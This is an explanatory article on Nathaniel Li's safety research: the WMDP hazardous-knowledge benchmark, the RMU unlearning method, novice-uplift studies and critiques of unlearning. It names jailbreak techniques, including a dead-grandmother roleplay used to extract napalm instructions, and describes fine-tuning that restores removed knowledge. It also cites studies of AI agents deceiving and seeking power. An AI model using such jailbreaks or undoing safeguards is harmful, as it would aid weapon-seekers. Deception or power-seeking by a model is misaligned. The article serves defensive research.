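# Nathaniel Li on unlearning hazardous knowledge and representation-level safety methods

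## Nathaniel Li's work and the case for removing dangerous knowledge

Nathaniel Li is an AI safety researcher who works on measuring and reducing the help that language models could give to people trying to build weapons. Li's best-known work is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions approximate hazardous knowledge, which is technical information that could help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The paper also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing such knowledge from a model after training. Li shares first authorship with Alexander Pan of the University of California, Berkeley. The paper has more than fifty authors, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale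 AI shared the advising role.

Most safeguards on language models work by training the model to withhold dangerous information. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed that developers also remove that information from the model.

### Career

Li studied computer science at UC Berkeley and was an early researcher and technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Li was fourth author of the 2023 MACHIAVELLI study, which used 134 text-based adventure games to measure whether AI agents deceive, cause harm or seek power. Li also wrote the paper on representation engineering with 20 co-authors. This approach to reading and altering a model's internal state inspired RMU.

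Li was at the Center for AI Safety when WMDP was released by Li and colleagues on 5 March 2024. By August, Li was at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. That month, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people had succeeded in talking models out of refusing. The paper lists Li's affiliations as Scale AI and UC Berkeley. At Scale AI, Li worked on tests of dual-use capabilities, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Li was also fourth author of the Virology Capabilities Test and one of four lead authors of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 very hard expert questions.

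Li's homepage still lists Scale AI as the current employer, but later papers describe it as a past job. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that Li, the third author, did the work while at Scale AI, which suggests that Li had left by about October 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar note about Li.

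Li then appears at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which developed Meta's Muse Spark models. Summer Yue, a WMDP co-author whom Li names as a supervisor, is the contact for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026). The aggregator PulseAugur lists Li as an author of that report in its entry *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*. Li and Yue are joint contacts for Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026), and Li is the only contact for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026). The June and July reports credit teams rather than individuals, so Li's role as contact does not show that Li made any particular judgement in them.

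Li has made few public statements outside joint work. On the homepage, Li summarises each paper in a sentence or two, describing WMDP as a benchmark "for measuring and mitigating the risk of malicious use" and calling human attacks over several turns a more realistic threat than automated ones. When TIME covered WMDP in March 2024, it quoted Hendrycks, Wang and co-author Anjali Gopal, a biosecurity researcher, but not Li. The case for removal is therefore best read as the shared position of WMDP's co-authors.

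### Basic concepts

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. As the model processes a passage, each layer computes further numbers called activations, or internal representations. Activations change with the input, whereas parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text, such as a company's own documents.

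Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, as Meta's testing of Muse Spark 1.1 illustrates. Meta used a variant that had not gone through refusal training to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. It rated the chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards lowered the rating without removing the model's scientific knowledge.

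A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. TIME recounted that, soon after ChatGPT's release, users got around its restrictions by asking it to play a dead grandmother who had been a chemical engineer at a napalm factory. Developers tend to fix such loopholes one at a time. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a method for generating jailbreaks systematically, which made this approach look inadequate.

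People can use a closed model only through its provider's service, often an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without sharing its parameters. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or can no longer use, chosen knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Removing a whole field of expertise is a different task, because nobody can list every sentence that contributes to it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* distinguishes legally required deletion from corrections a developer wants to make, places safety uses in the second category, and suggests that correction can be useful without a formal guarantee. That standard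 is reasonable for reducing accidental harm, but weaker against an attacker searching for whatever knowledge remains.

### The argument for removal

Li and colleagues begin with the danger that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. A coding assistant might help a novice attack a power grid, and a biology assistant might solve laboratory problems that hold up a would-be weapon maker. They argue that knowledge matters even though such people must also obtain reagents and equipment, because laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may loosen those physical limits. Some knowledge also helps an attacker get around the limits, such as knowing the weaknesses in the checks on DNA orders. And an attacker who knows of a more dangerous agent can do more damage, even if the other obstacles remain.

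The evidence for this premise was thin in early 2024. TIME pointed out that GPT-4 answered 82% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while recent research suggested that it gave would-be bioterrorists no more help than the internet did. The study Li co-authored provided firmer evidence two years later. Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult biosecurity-related tasks and found that those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The participants worked on computers rather than in laboratories, so the result supports the claim about knowledge but leaves open how much of that knowledge would carry over into practical work.

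If models do provide such help, developers need to measure it. The WMDP paper objected that existing evaluations were private and narrow. Developers tested for specific abilities, such as building a biological weapon from start to finish or hacking well enough to copy a model's own weights out of the company. A model that fails a few such tests may still help someone build a weapon by a route nobody tested. Outside researchers also can't use private tests to develop a remedy, so Li and coauthors built a public benchmark before proposing a method of removal.

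They then considered the existing remedies. The main one was refusal training, which jailbreaks defeat. In the 2026 novice study, 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is self-reported, and some participants had experience prompting or evaluating models. It indicates that refusals did not much hinder these users, but it does not measure how often a refusal would stop a request for help with a weapon.

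Another remedy is to filter hazardous text out of the data before training. Li and colleagues objected that an attacker could put the information back by fine-tuning, and that most people who use a model have no say in its training data. Later evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge in a model of genetic sequences, though they noted that filtering has sometimes held up well in language models.

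Unlearning is supposed to work where refusal fails because it acts on the knowledge itself. In its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety contrasted safeguards that teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge with methods that remove it. A jailbreak may still get the model to try to answer, but the model no longer has the knowledge to answer usefully.

This case depends on the knowledge actually being removed. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told TIME that it is fairly easy to test whether a model answers questions but much harder to establish that the information is gone. Hendrycks replied that the researchers had checked in several ways and thought the technique was likely to be robust. Li and colleagues were more guarded in the paper, writing that because RMU alters only three layers of a model, it "perhaps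 obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Closed models and the authors' threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. The WMDP Benchmark assumes an attacker who uses a closed model through an API. This attacker sees the model's output and the scores it gives to possible next words, but not its activations or parameters. The attacker can try jailbreaks and also use the provider's fine-tuning service to teach the model hazardous material.

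The provider has an advantage in this setting. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, proposes that the provider apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before the customer can use it. This should remove any hazardous knowledge introduced by the customer's data.

The timing also explains why the authors can criticize data filtering as vulnerable to fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning undoes unlearning too. A developer can filter data only before training, whereas a provider can repeat unlearning whenever a customer has changed the model. Each model that customers fine-tune then needs an extra procedure, which has its own side effects.

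Unlearning hazardous knowledge before releasing an open-weight model would stop people from misusing the model exactly as downloaded, but Li and colleagues accept that malicious users could "trivially" put the information back. In their own experiment, they applied RMU to a small open model, and fine-tuning it on cybersecurity texts then restored its performance on the cyber questions. They add that their work does not address the risk that would arise if open models came to match closed ones. This is a large exception because attackers can choose which model to use.

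Li's later work at Meta concerns a similar closed setting. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Muse Spark Contemplating, reasoning that users cannot access the underlying model. The safeguards Meta describes include refusals, measures against persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' activity. The company withholds the full list to avoid weakening them.

### The cost to defenders and structured access

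Unlearning takes knowledge away from every user of a model, including those who would use it for protection. Li and colleagues consider this problem most serious in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same expertise. Their example is anomaly detection, which automatically spots unusual activity on a network. Understanding it better would help an intruder imitate normal traffic and help the operator of a power grid notice the intruder.

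Li and his co-authors think biology contains more knowledge that is mainly useful for attack than cybersecurity does. They argue that a model could lose the history of past bioweapons programmes with little effect on its usefulness for general biology or for developing countermeasures. They therefore regard the biology questions as the best guide to what developers should remove, and the cyber questions as useful chiefly for measurement. They did not attempt removal in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general capabilities. According to TIME, the researchers' reasons were that dangerous and ordinary knowledge are more closely entangled in chemistry and that chemical knowledge could enable less harm.

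Even in biology, someone has to decide what knowledge the public can do without. WMDP includes research on viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists modify to carry genetic material into cells. Li and his coauthors acknowledge the value of this research for gene therapy but judge that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and might do harm. A gene therapy researcher who relies on a public model could fairly disagree. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the intended material.

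To address these drawbacks, they propose structured access, an idea they take from Toby Shevlane's 2022 work on AI deployment. The provider serves the restricted model to the general public and gives the full one to approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people who test models for weaknesses. OpenAI had already done something similar by giving selected testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. The scheme requires what banks call "know your customer" checks, in which the provider verifies each applicant's identity and intentions. Much of the difficulty then lies in the vetting, because intentions are harder to verify than identity and a provider that vets too strictly will turn away the defenders the scheme is meant to serve.

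*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* raises the deeper objection that a model may combine pieces of seemingly harmless information for a harmful purpose. The WMDP authors partly anticipate this by targeting the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, expecting that a model without them will be less able to assemble the whole. But the more ordinary the components are, the more legitimate work their removal will damage. The disagreement depends on how much of the knowledge needed for a weapon is specialised enough to remove without much of this damage. The WMDP authors' caution about chemistry and cybersecurity suggests that the share varies a good deal from field to field.

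Li and colleagues present unlearning as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution", and several of the other measures they propose don't involve language models. They suggest screening all orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. They also call for closing gaps in the US rules on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and for better oversight of automated and contract laboratories. Because these controls apply to materials and services, they would still hinder an attacker who got information from an open-weight model.

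## Measuring hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and later tests

Researchers need to measure hazardous knowledge to judge a method of removing it, but a public test could itself help an attacker. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking about material closely related to the dangerous information rather than the information itself. Their test, WMDP, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

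### Writing the questions

WMDP starts with a threat model for each field, which sets out the steps an attacker would take and the points where a language model might help. The biological model runs from the idea for an attack through designing, building and testing an agent, with each test's results used to improve the next design. Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that can spread through a population, because they expect advances in synthetic biology to add most to that danger. The cyber model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control of the machine unnoticed. The chemical model covers obtaining ingredients, making and purifying a substance, transporting it and using it, all without alerting the authorities.

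These threat models determined what the test emphasises. Of the 1,987 cyber questions, 1,242 are about finding weaknesses and building tools, which the authors describe as often the hardest part of an attack. Once someone has packaged such a tool, people with far less skill can use it. Only 20 questions are about gathering information on a target. In biology, the test has little on releasing pandemic agents, one of the most dangerous steps, because the authors added nothing beyond what the questions on historical weapons already covered.

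The writers looked for questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. A precursor is something a person would need to learn first. Published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones. A neighbour is close to sensitive material in subject but less hazardous. The writers used neighbours in chemistry, where a topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to highly sensitive. A component is one part of a weapon, such as the mechanism that triggers a piece of malicious software. Many components have innocent uses, so the writers favoured those that are mainly useful to attackers.

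At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The authors immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those fields for sensitive content. The authors also took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls on military and dual-use technology.

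### Testing the proxy

The screening left Li and colleagues with 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, which they used to check whether WMDP is a good proxy. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on these questions before and after applying RMU. Both times, the model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. Unlearning that targeted the public test had apparently also affected the more dangerous knowledge.

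The comparison supports using the public questions to stand in for more sensitive questions of the same kind, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small model, and with only 122 questions, a score near Zephyr's original 64% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The private questions also came from the same writing process and have the same format, so a flaw in the format would affect both sets. The comparison doesn't show how closely either set tracks the ability to build a weapon.

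The authors think a low score is more informative than a high one. A model without knowledge of the precursors and components probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A model with that knowledge may still be unable to combine it into the right sequence of steps. Relying on a low score assumes that the model's answers reflect its knowledge. That assumption is safer for a model that never learned the material than for one that developers have altered to hide it.

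Li and colleagues also acknowledge several limits. They drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model could answer correctly from memory without understanding the material. The fixed questions don't keep up with changing threats and technologies. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model would give timely, useful help while a user plans and carries out an attack. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety". They suggest that developers treat a score above some threshold as a reason for fuller testing, such as having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

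### Questions that models can answer by shortcuts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP's biology questions to test models whose training data they had filtered, and found a more specific weakness in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When they gave three language models the four answers to each question but not the question itself, the models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate expected from chance.

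All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. One of the three, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is less likely to have memorised the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a more robust set of 868.

Their model trained on unfiltered data scored 53% on the full biology test, 73% on the 405 shortcut questions and 43% on the remaining 868. Their model trained on strictly filtered data scored 40%, 49% and 35%, respectively. Filtering therefore lowered the score by about 13 points on the full test but by only 8.5 on the remaining 868 questions.

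However, some of the 405 "shortcut" questions may still test knowledge of biology. Removing biological text from the training data lowered the score on them by 24 points, but it should have made little difference if models could answer them all without any biology. A well-informed model can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The robust set therefore probably excludes some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that models can answer by exploiting the multiple-choice format.

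O'Brien and colleagues also tried a format that doesn't show the model the four answers together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and took the highest-scoring answer as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with the answer "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance, so their higher scores on the multiple-choice version may come partly from comparing the options.

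These results complicate using 25% as the expected score for a model without hazardous knowledge. A model that knows no virology could still score 46% by choosing the longest answer. If unlearning lowers a model's score to nearly 25%, it may have damaged the model's ability to handle the questions as well as removed knowledge.

### Scores since 2024

When WMDP came out, GPT-4 already scored high in biology but lower in chemistry (64.7%) and cybersecurity (55.3%). In July 2026, Meta reported biology scores of 89.0% for its Muse Spark 1.1 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also cited a group of human experts who had scored about 60% on a subset of WMDP questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model built for programming, gives scores for several open-weight models.

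| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0 | 87.0 | Meta |
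| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 86.3 | Meta |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 85.5 | Meta |

Chemistry scores have risen much more than biology scores, partly because they started lower. In biology, the better open-weight models are within about four points of GPT-5.5. Differences among the top scores mean little, because the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of about two points on biology and more than four on chemistry. The 1.4-point difference between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5 in biology, for example, could easily be chance.

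The testers also used different methods. Li and colleagues took as the model's answer whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still used that method for the chemistry questions. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training, ran competing models at high reasoning effort, and excluded refusals and occasional errors before calculating scores. Part of the rise in scores since GPT-4 may therefore come from letting models reason before answering. Another part may come from models having trained on the questions, which have been public since March 2024.

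A test on which models score this close to the maximum can still detect a large loss of knowledge, so it remains useful for research on unlearning and data filtering. It can also separate weaker models from stronger ones, but it is much less useful for tracking progress among the strongest. Between Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1, the biology score rose only from 88.4% to 89.0%, while the score on Meta's BioDesign Tools test, in which a model uses specialist software on tasks such as protein design, rose from 39.2 to 55.2 out of 100.

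The contrast is even sharper in cybersecurity. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of professional-level security puzzles, with a single attempt at each. But on ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack, it solved only 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 in the same time, according to OpenAI. Meta now uses Cybench as a screening test and gives harder tests to models that do well on it. Li and his colleagues suggested a similar role for a high score on WMDP.

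### Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test

Li's next major benchmark addressed the ceiling problem, but for general academic ability. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test covering dozens of academic subjects. The organisers wanted questions at the limits of expert knowledge that software could still mark. The exam had 3,000 questions at first and now has 2,500 public ones and a private set for checking whether developers have fitted their models too closely to the public set.

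Subject experts around the world wrote the questions, some of which include images. Each question needed a single clear answer that nobody could quickly find online. The organisers first tested every question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback, and organisers and experts made the final selection. After publication, the organisers asked the public to report doubtful questions, which was sensible because few people are qualified to check the answers.

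The organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer, so early scores were bound to be low and are a poor guide to how far models were behind experts in general. A more revealing early finding was that models gave wrong answers with great confidence. Their calibration error, the gap between how confident they were and how often they were right, was above 70%. Meta's July 2026 figures for miscalibration on the exam range from 23.4 for Muse Spark 1.1 to 50.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests improvement if the two measures are comparable.

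Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now lists the original exam among "legacy" evaluations in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its current index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a newer version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to WMDP's original purpose. It covers practical problems in virology experiments, including know-how that scientists usually pick up in a laboratory. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify every correct one. A question with ten statements has 1,024 possible combinations, so guessing is far less effective than on WMDP.

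Expert virologists averaged 22.2% when given 15 to 30 minutes per question and allowed any resources except language models and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model in the original study outperformed 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities. In July 2026, Meta reported 52.0% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 52.1% for GPT-5.5, more than twice the expert average. These scores are stronger evidence of useful laboratory advice than a high WMDP score, and they leave more room to measure progress. They don't show whether a novice could understand the advice and act on it.

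### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

In the novice study that Li co-authored, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can use the knowledge in language models. They recruited 10 people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between doing tasks with language models and with only the internet. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, but had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Most of these 47 completed one computing task, either with or without models. The study used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

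After statistical adjustment, novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without, which makes them about three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure of 4.16 times is higher, but its 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which put them ahead of the experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other task sets that had an expert comparison. The exception was a molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The models alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices could have gained more by using them better.

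Models gave novices a clear advantage in seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and did not have to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. More generally, participants knew whether they had access to models, which may have affected their effort, and a few found exam questions online.

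A 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices produced a less alarming result. Among those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the computer study, a novice succeeded by giving a correct answer, while a novice in the laboratory had to carry out a series of procedures in which one failure could undo the rest. For example, a novice with a 55% chance of completing each step of a five-step process has only about a 5% chance of finishing. If a model raises the chance to 75% on two of the steps but doesn't help with the other three, where manual skill matters more, the chance of finishing rises to about 9%.

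The trial was probably too small to detect a gain of that size. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported percentages correspond to roughly four people finishing with models and five without. With so few successes, the trial provides evidence against a very large benefit but can't rule out a moderate one. Both studies used models available in 2025, so neither measures how much help a novice could get from the stronger models released since.

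## How RMU removes knowledge by changing a model's internal activations

Researchers in representation engineering, the approach that inspired RMU, look for concepts in a model's activations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer computes thousands of these numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in space. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) showed that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in that space. Li was the paper's twelfth author.

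### Reading and steering a concept

To find the direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues gave a model true statements and instructed it to respond honestly in one run and dishonestly in another. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and calculated the direction in which the differences varied most. The position of a new activation along this direction gives an honesty score. On examples not used in the calculation, the score distinguished honest from dishonest runs more than 90% of the time.

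The researchers also used the same direction to change the model's behaviour. When they added it to the activations, a model that had been told to lie gave a true answer. When they subtracted it, an honest model placed the world's highest mountain in the United States. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their best method raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters from 35.9% to 54.0%.

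That method calculated a new direction for every question, which more than tripled the computing needed for an answer. Another version used less computing by fine-tuning the model until its activations shifted by themselves, and it scored 47.5%. RMU similarly fine-tunes a model towards chosen activations.

Zou and colleagues also found that a direction can predict a concept without controlling it. In tests on how good or bad a situation is, strengthening the direction that predicted the answer most accurately had almost no effect on the model's output. The first unlearning method released with WMDP had a similar problem.

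### From CUT to RMU

The first release of WMDP used Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which was meant to leave the model with a novice's knowledge of hazardous subjects. For keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing", Li and colleagues told the original model that it was a novice at the subject, then that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction that was supposed to represent a lack of knowledge. CUT fine-tuned the model to move its activations on hazardous text in that direction.

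Li and colleagues then ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of CUT to see what each contributed. They found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the novice direction contributed little. RMU therefore uses a random direction. It performs as well as CUT and doesn't need the keywords and prompts. This result also undermines the original explanation, because a random direction has no particular connection with being a novice.

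### The algorithm step by step

RMU needs two copies of the model: a frozen copy that never changes and an updated copy that training alters. It also needs a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of harmless text. Before training, the developer picks one layer, ℓ, and a random direction, u, which stays the same throughout. Training then tries to minimise a total made up of two losses, or penalties:

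Forget loss = average of ‖h_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens in the forget set

Retain loss = average of ‖h_updated(t) − h_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens in the retain set

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here t is a token, and h_updated(t) and h_frozen(t) are the activations that the two copies compute for it at layer ℓ. The vector u has length 1, and the number c sets how far along u the target lies. The symbol ‖ ‖² means squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The number α sets how heavily to penalise changes on harmless text.

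Suppose each token has only two activations. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 6.5, so the target cu is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token has activations of (1, 0), so its forget loss is (1 − 3.9)² + (0 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 27.04 = 35.45. Training has moved a harmless token's activations from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), which gives a retain loss of 0.01. Multiplying this by an α of 1,200 adds 12, for a total loss of 47.45.

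Training now adjusts the parameters to move the hazardous token's activations towards (3.9, 5.2) and the harmless token's back towards (0, 1). Suppose they reach (3.5, 4.8) and (0.01, 1). The forget loss is then 0.32 and the weighted retain loss is 0.12, so the total has fallen to 0.44. The hazardous token's activations have grown from a length of 1 to about 5.9, while the harmless token's are almost back where they started.

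RMU calculates the losses at layer ℓ but updates parameters in that layer and the two before it. Within those layers, it changes only the multilayer perceptrons, which Li and colleagues regard as storing knowledge. Limiting the updates saves memory, which helped them apply RMU to a model with 34 billion parameters. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated between updates on the two subjects.

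RMU's settings vary a good deal between models, so anyone applying it to a new model has to search for suitable values. Li and colleagues used layer 7, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200, for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, with c at 300 and α at 350, for Yi-34B.

### Choosing the texts

The biology forget set consists of research papers that the question writers had used as sources. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model select passages with detailed instructions for attacks. RMU did not train on the WMDP questions themselves, so a lower score can't come from just suppressing those questions. But in biology, the training texts were still closely related to the test.

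For the retain set, Li and colleagues first gathered harmless material from the same fields, such as general biology papers and texts about databases and operating systems. They got better results with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because it differs clearly from the forget set. If the two sets are too similar, the retain loss can restore the knowledge that the forget loss is disrupting. But general encyclopedia articles do little to help RMU distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

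### Results in 2024

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on WMDP almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one percentage point. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods. LLMU trains a model to predict unwanted text badly. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set.

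| Model and method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
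| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

The rival methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more damage to the model's general abilities. LLMU and SCRUB also badly damaged Zephyr's conversational ability. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests this ability, fell from 7.33 to 1.00 with LLMU and 1.43 with SCRUB, but only to 7.10 with RMU. The comparison was not very demanding, though, because SCRUB and SSD were originally methods for image classifiers, and SCRUB works poorly without most of the relevant training data, which the researchers did not have.

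Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, so chemistry scores help show how selective RMU is. Zephyr's score stayed at 45.8%, and Yi's fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

The damage was much greater in subjects close to the forget set. Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly below chance, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Its college biology score fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose most of its virology and computer security knowledge with little effect on its average score.

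Li and colleagues found the same problem when they used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr, though the damage to neighbouring subjects varied widely. Removing law lowered the model's score on jurisprudence, which they wanted it to retain, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%. The model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance in jurisprudence and about a fifth in econometrics.

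Later researchers designed tests for this kind of damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that using RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge reduced accuracy by about 1% on MMLU but by 51% on closely related harmless questions.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, trace the damage to the forget loss. They show that this loss has two parts: the distance between the average activation and the target, and the spread of individual activations around that average. Reducing the loss to zero eliminates the spread, so every token in the forget set ends up with the same activation. For example, if a model has learned that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer, its later layers can then no longer distinguish the two parents.

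To test this, they taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Their method, PINT, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. PINT makes the activations uninformative about the next token in the forget set, without forcing them all to the same point.

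This test was deliberately hard because the facts to remove and the facts to keep concerned the same people. PINT's advantage was smaller across eight tests of unlearning, where it averaged 0.95 and no other method exceeded 0.90, on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting with no other damage to the model. On Llama-3-70B, PINT reduced the WMDP cyber score from 53.0% to 27.6% and the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. But Shkabrii and colleagues reported no comparison with RMU on that model, and the model could again have lost knowledge of computer security without much change in its MMLU average.

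### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

RMU can also make a model fail at a question that it normally answers correctly. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Zephyr-7B which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model still answered "chlorophyll", but it produced "This is a saaaa" when they put a preface with terms such as "biosecurity" before the question.

Researchers measured how hazardous context affects the model's answers to harmless questions by placing a WMDP question before each MMLU question and marking only the MMLU answer. The original Zephyr scored 55.9%, while the RMU version scored 29.5%, down from 56.5% without the hazardous context. This matters because a student or safety officer may mention a dangerous pathogen before asking something harmless.

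Ling and colleagues argue that the problem comes from RMU's random target, which may be far from any activation that the later layers can process normally. Their method, RA², collects 5,000 reference points from the model's activations on harmless text and moves the activation of each hazardous token towards the nearest few. The model then scored 42.2% on the MMLU questions with hazardous context, and its WMDP scores were only slightly higher than after RMU.

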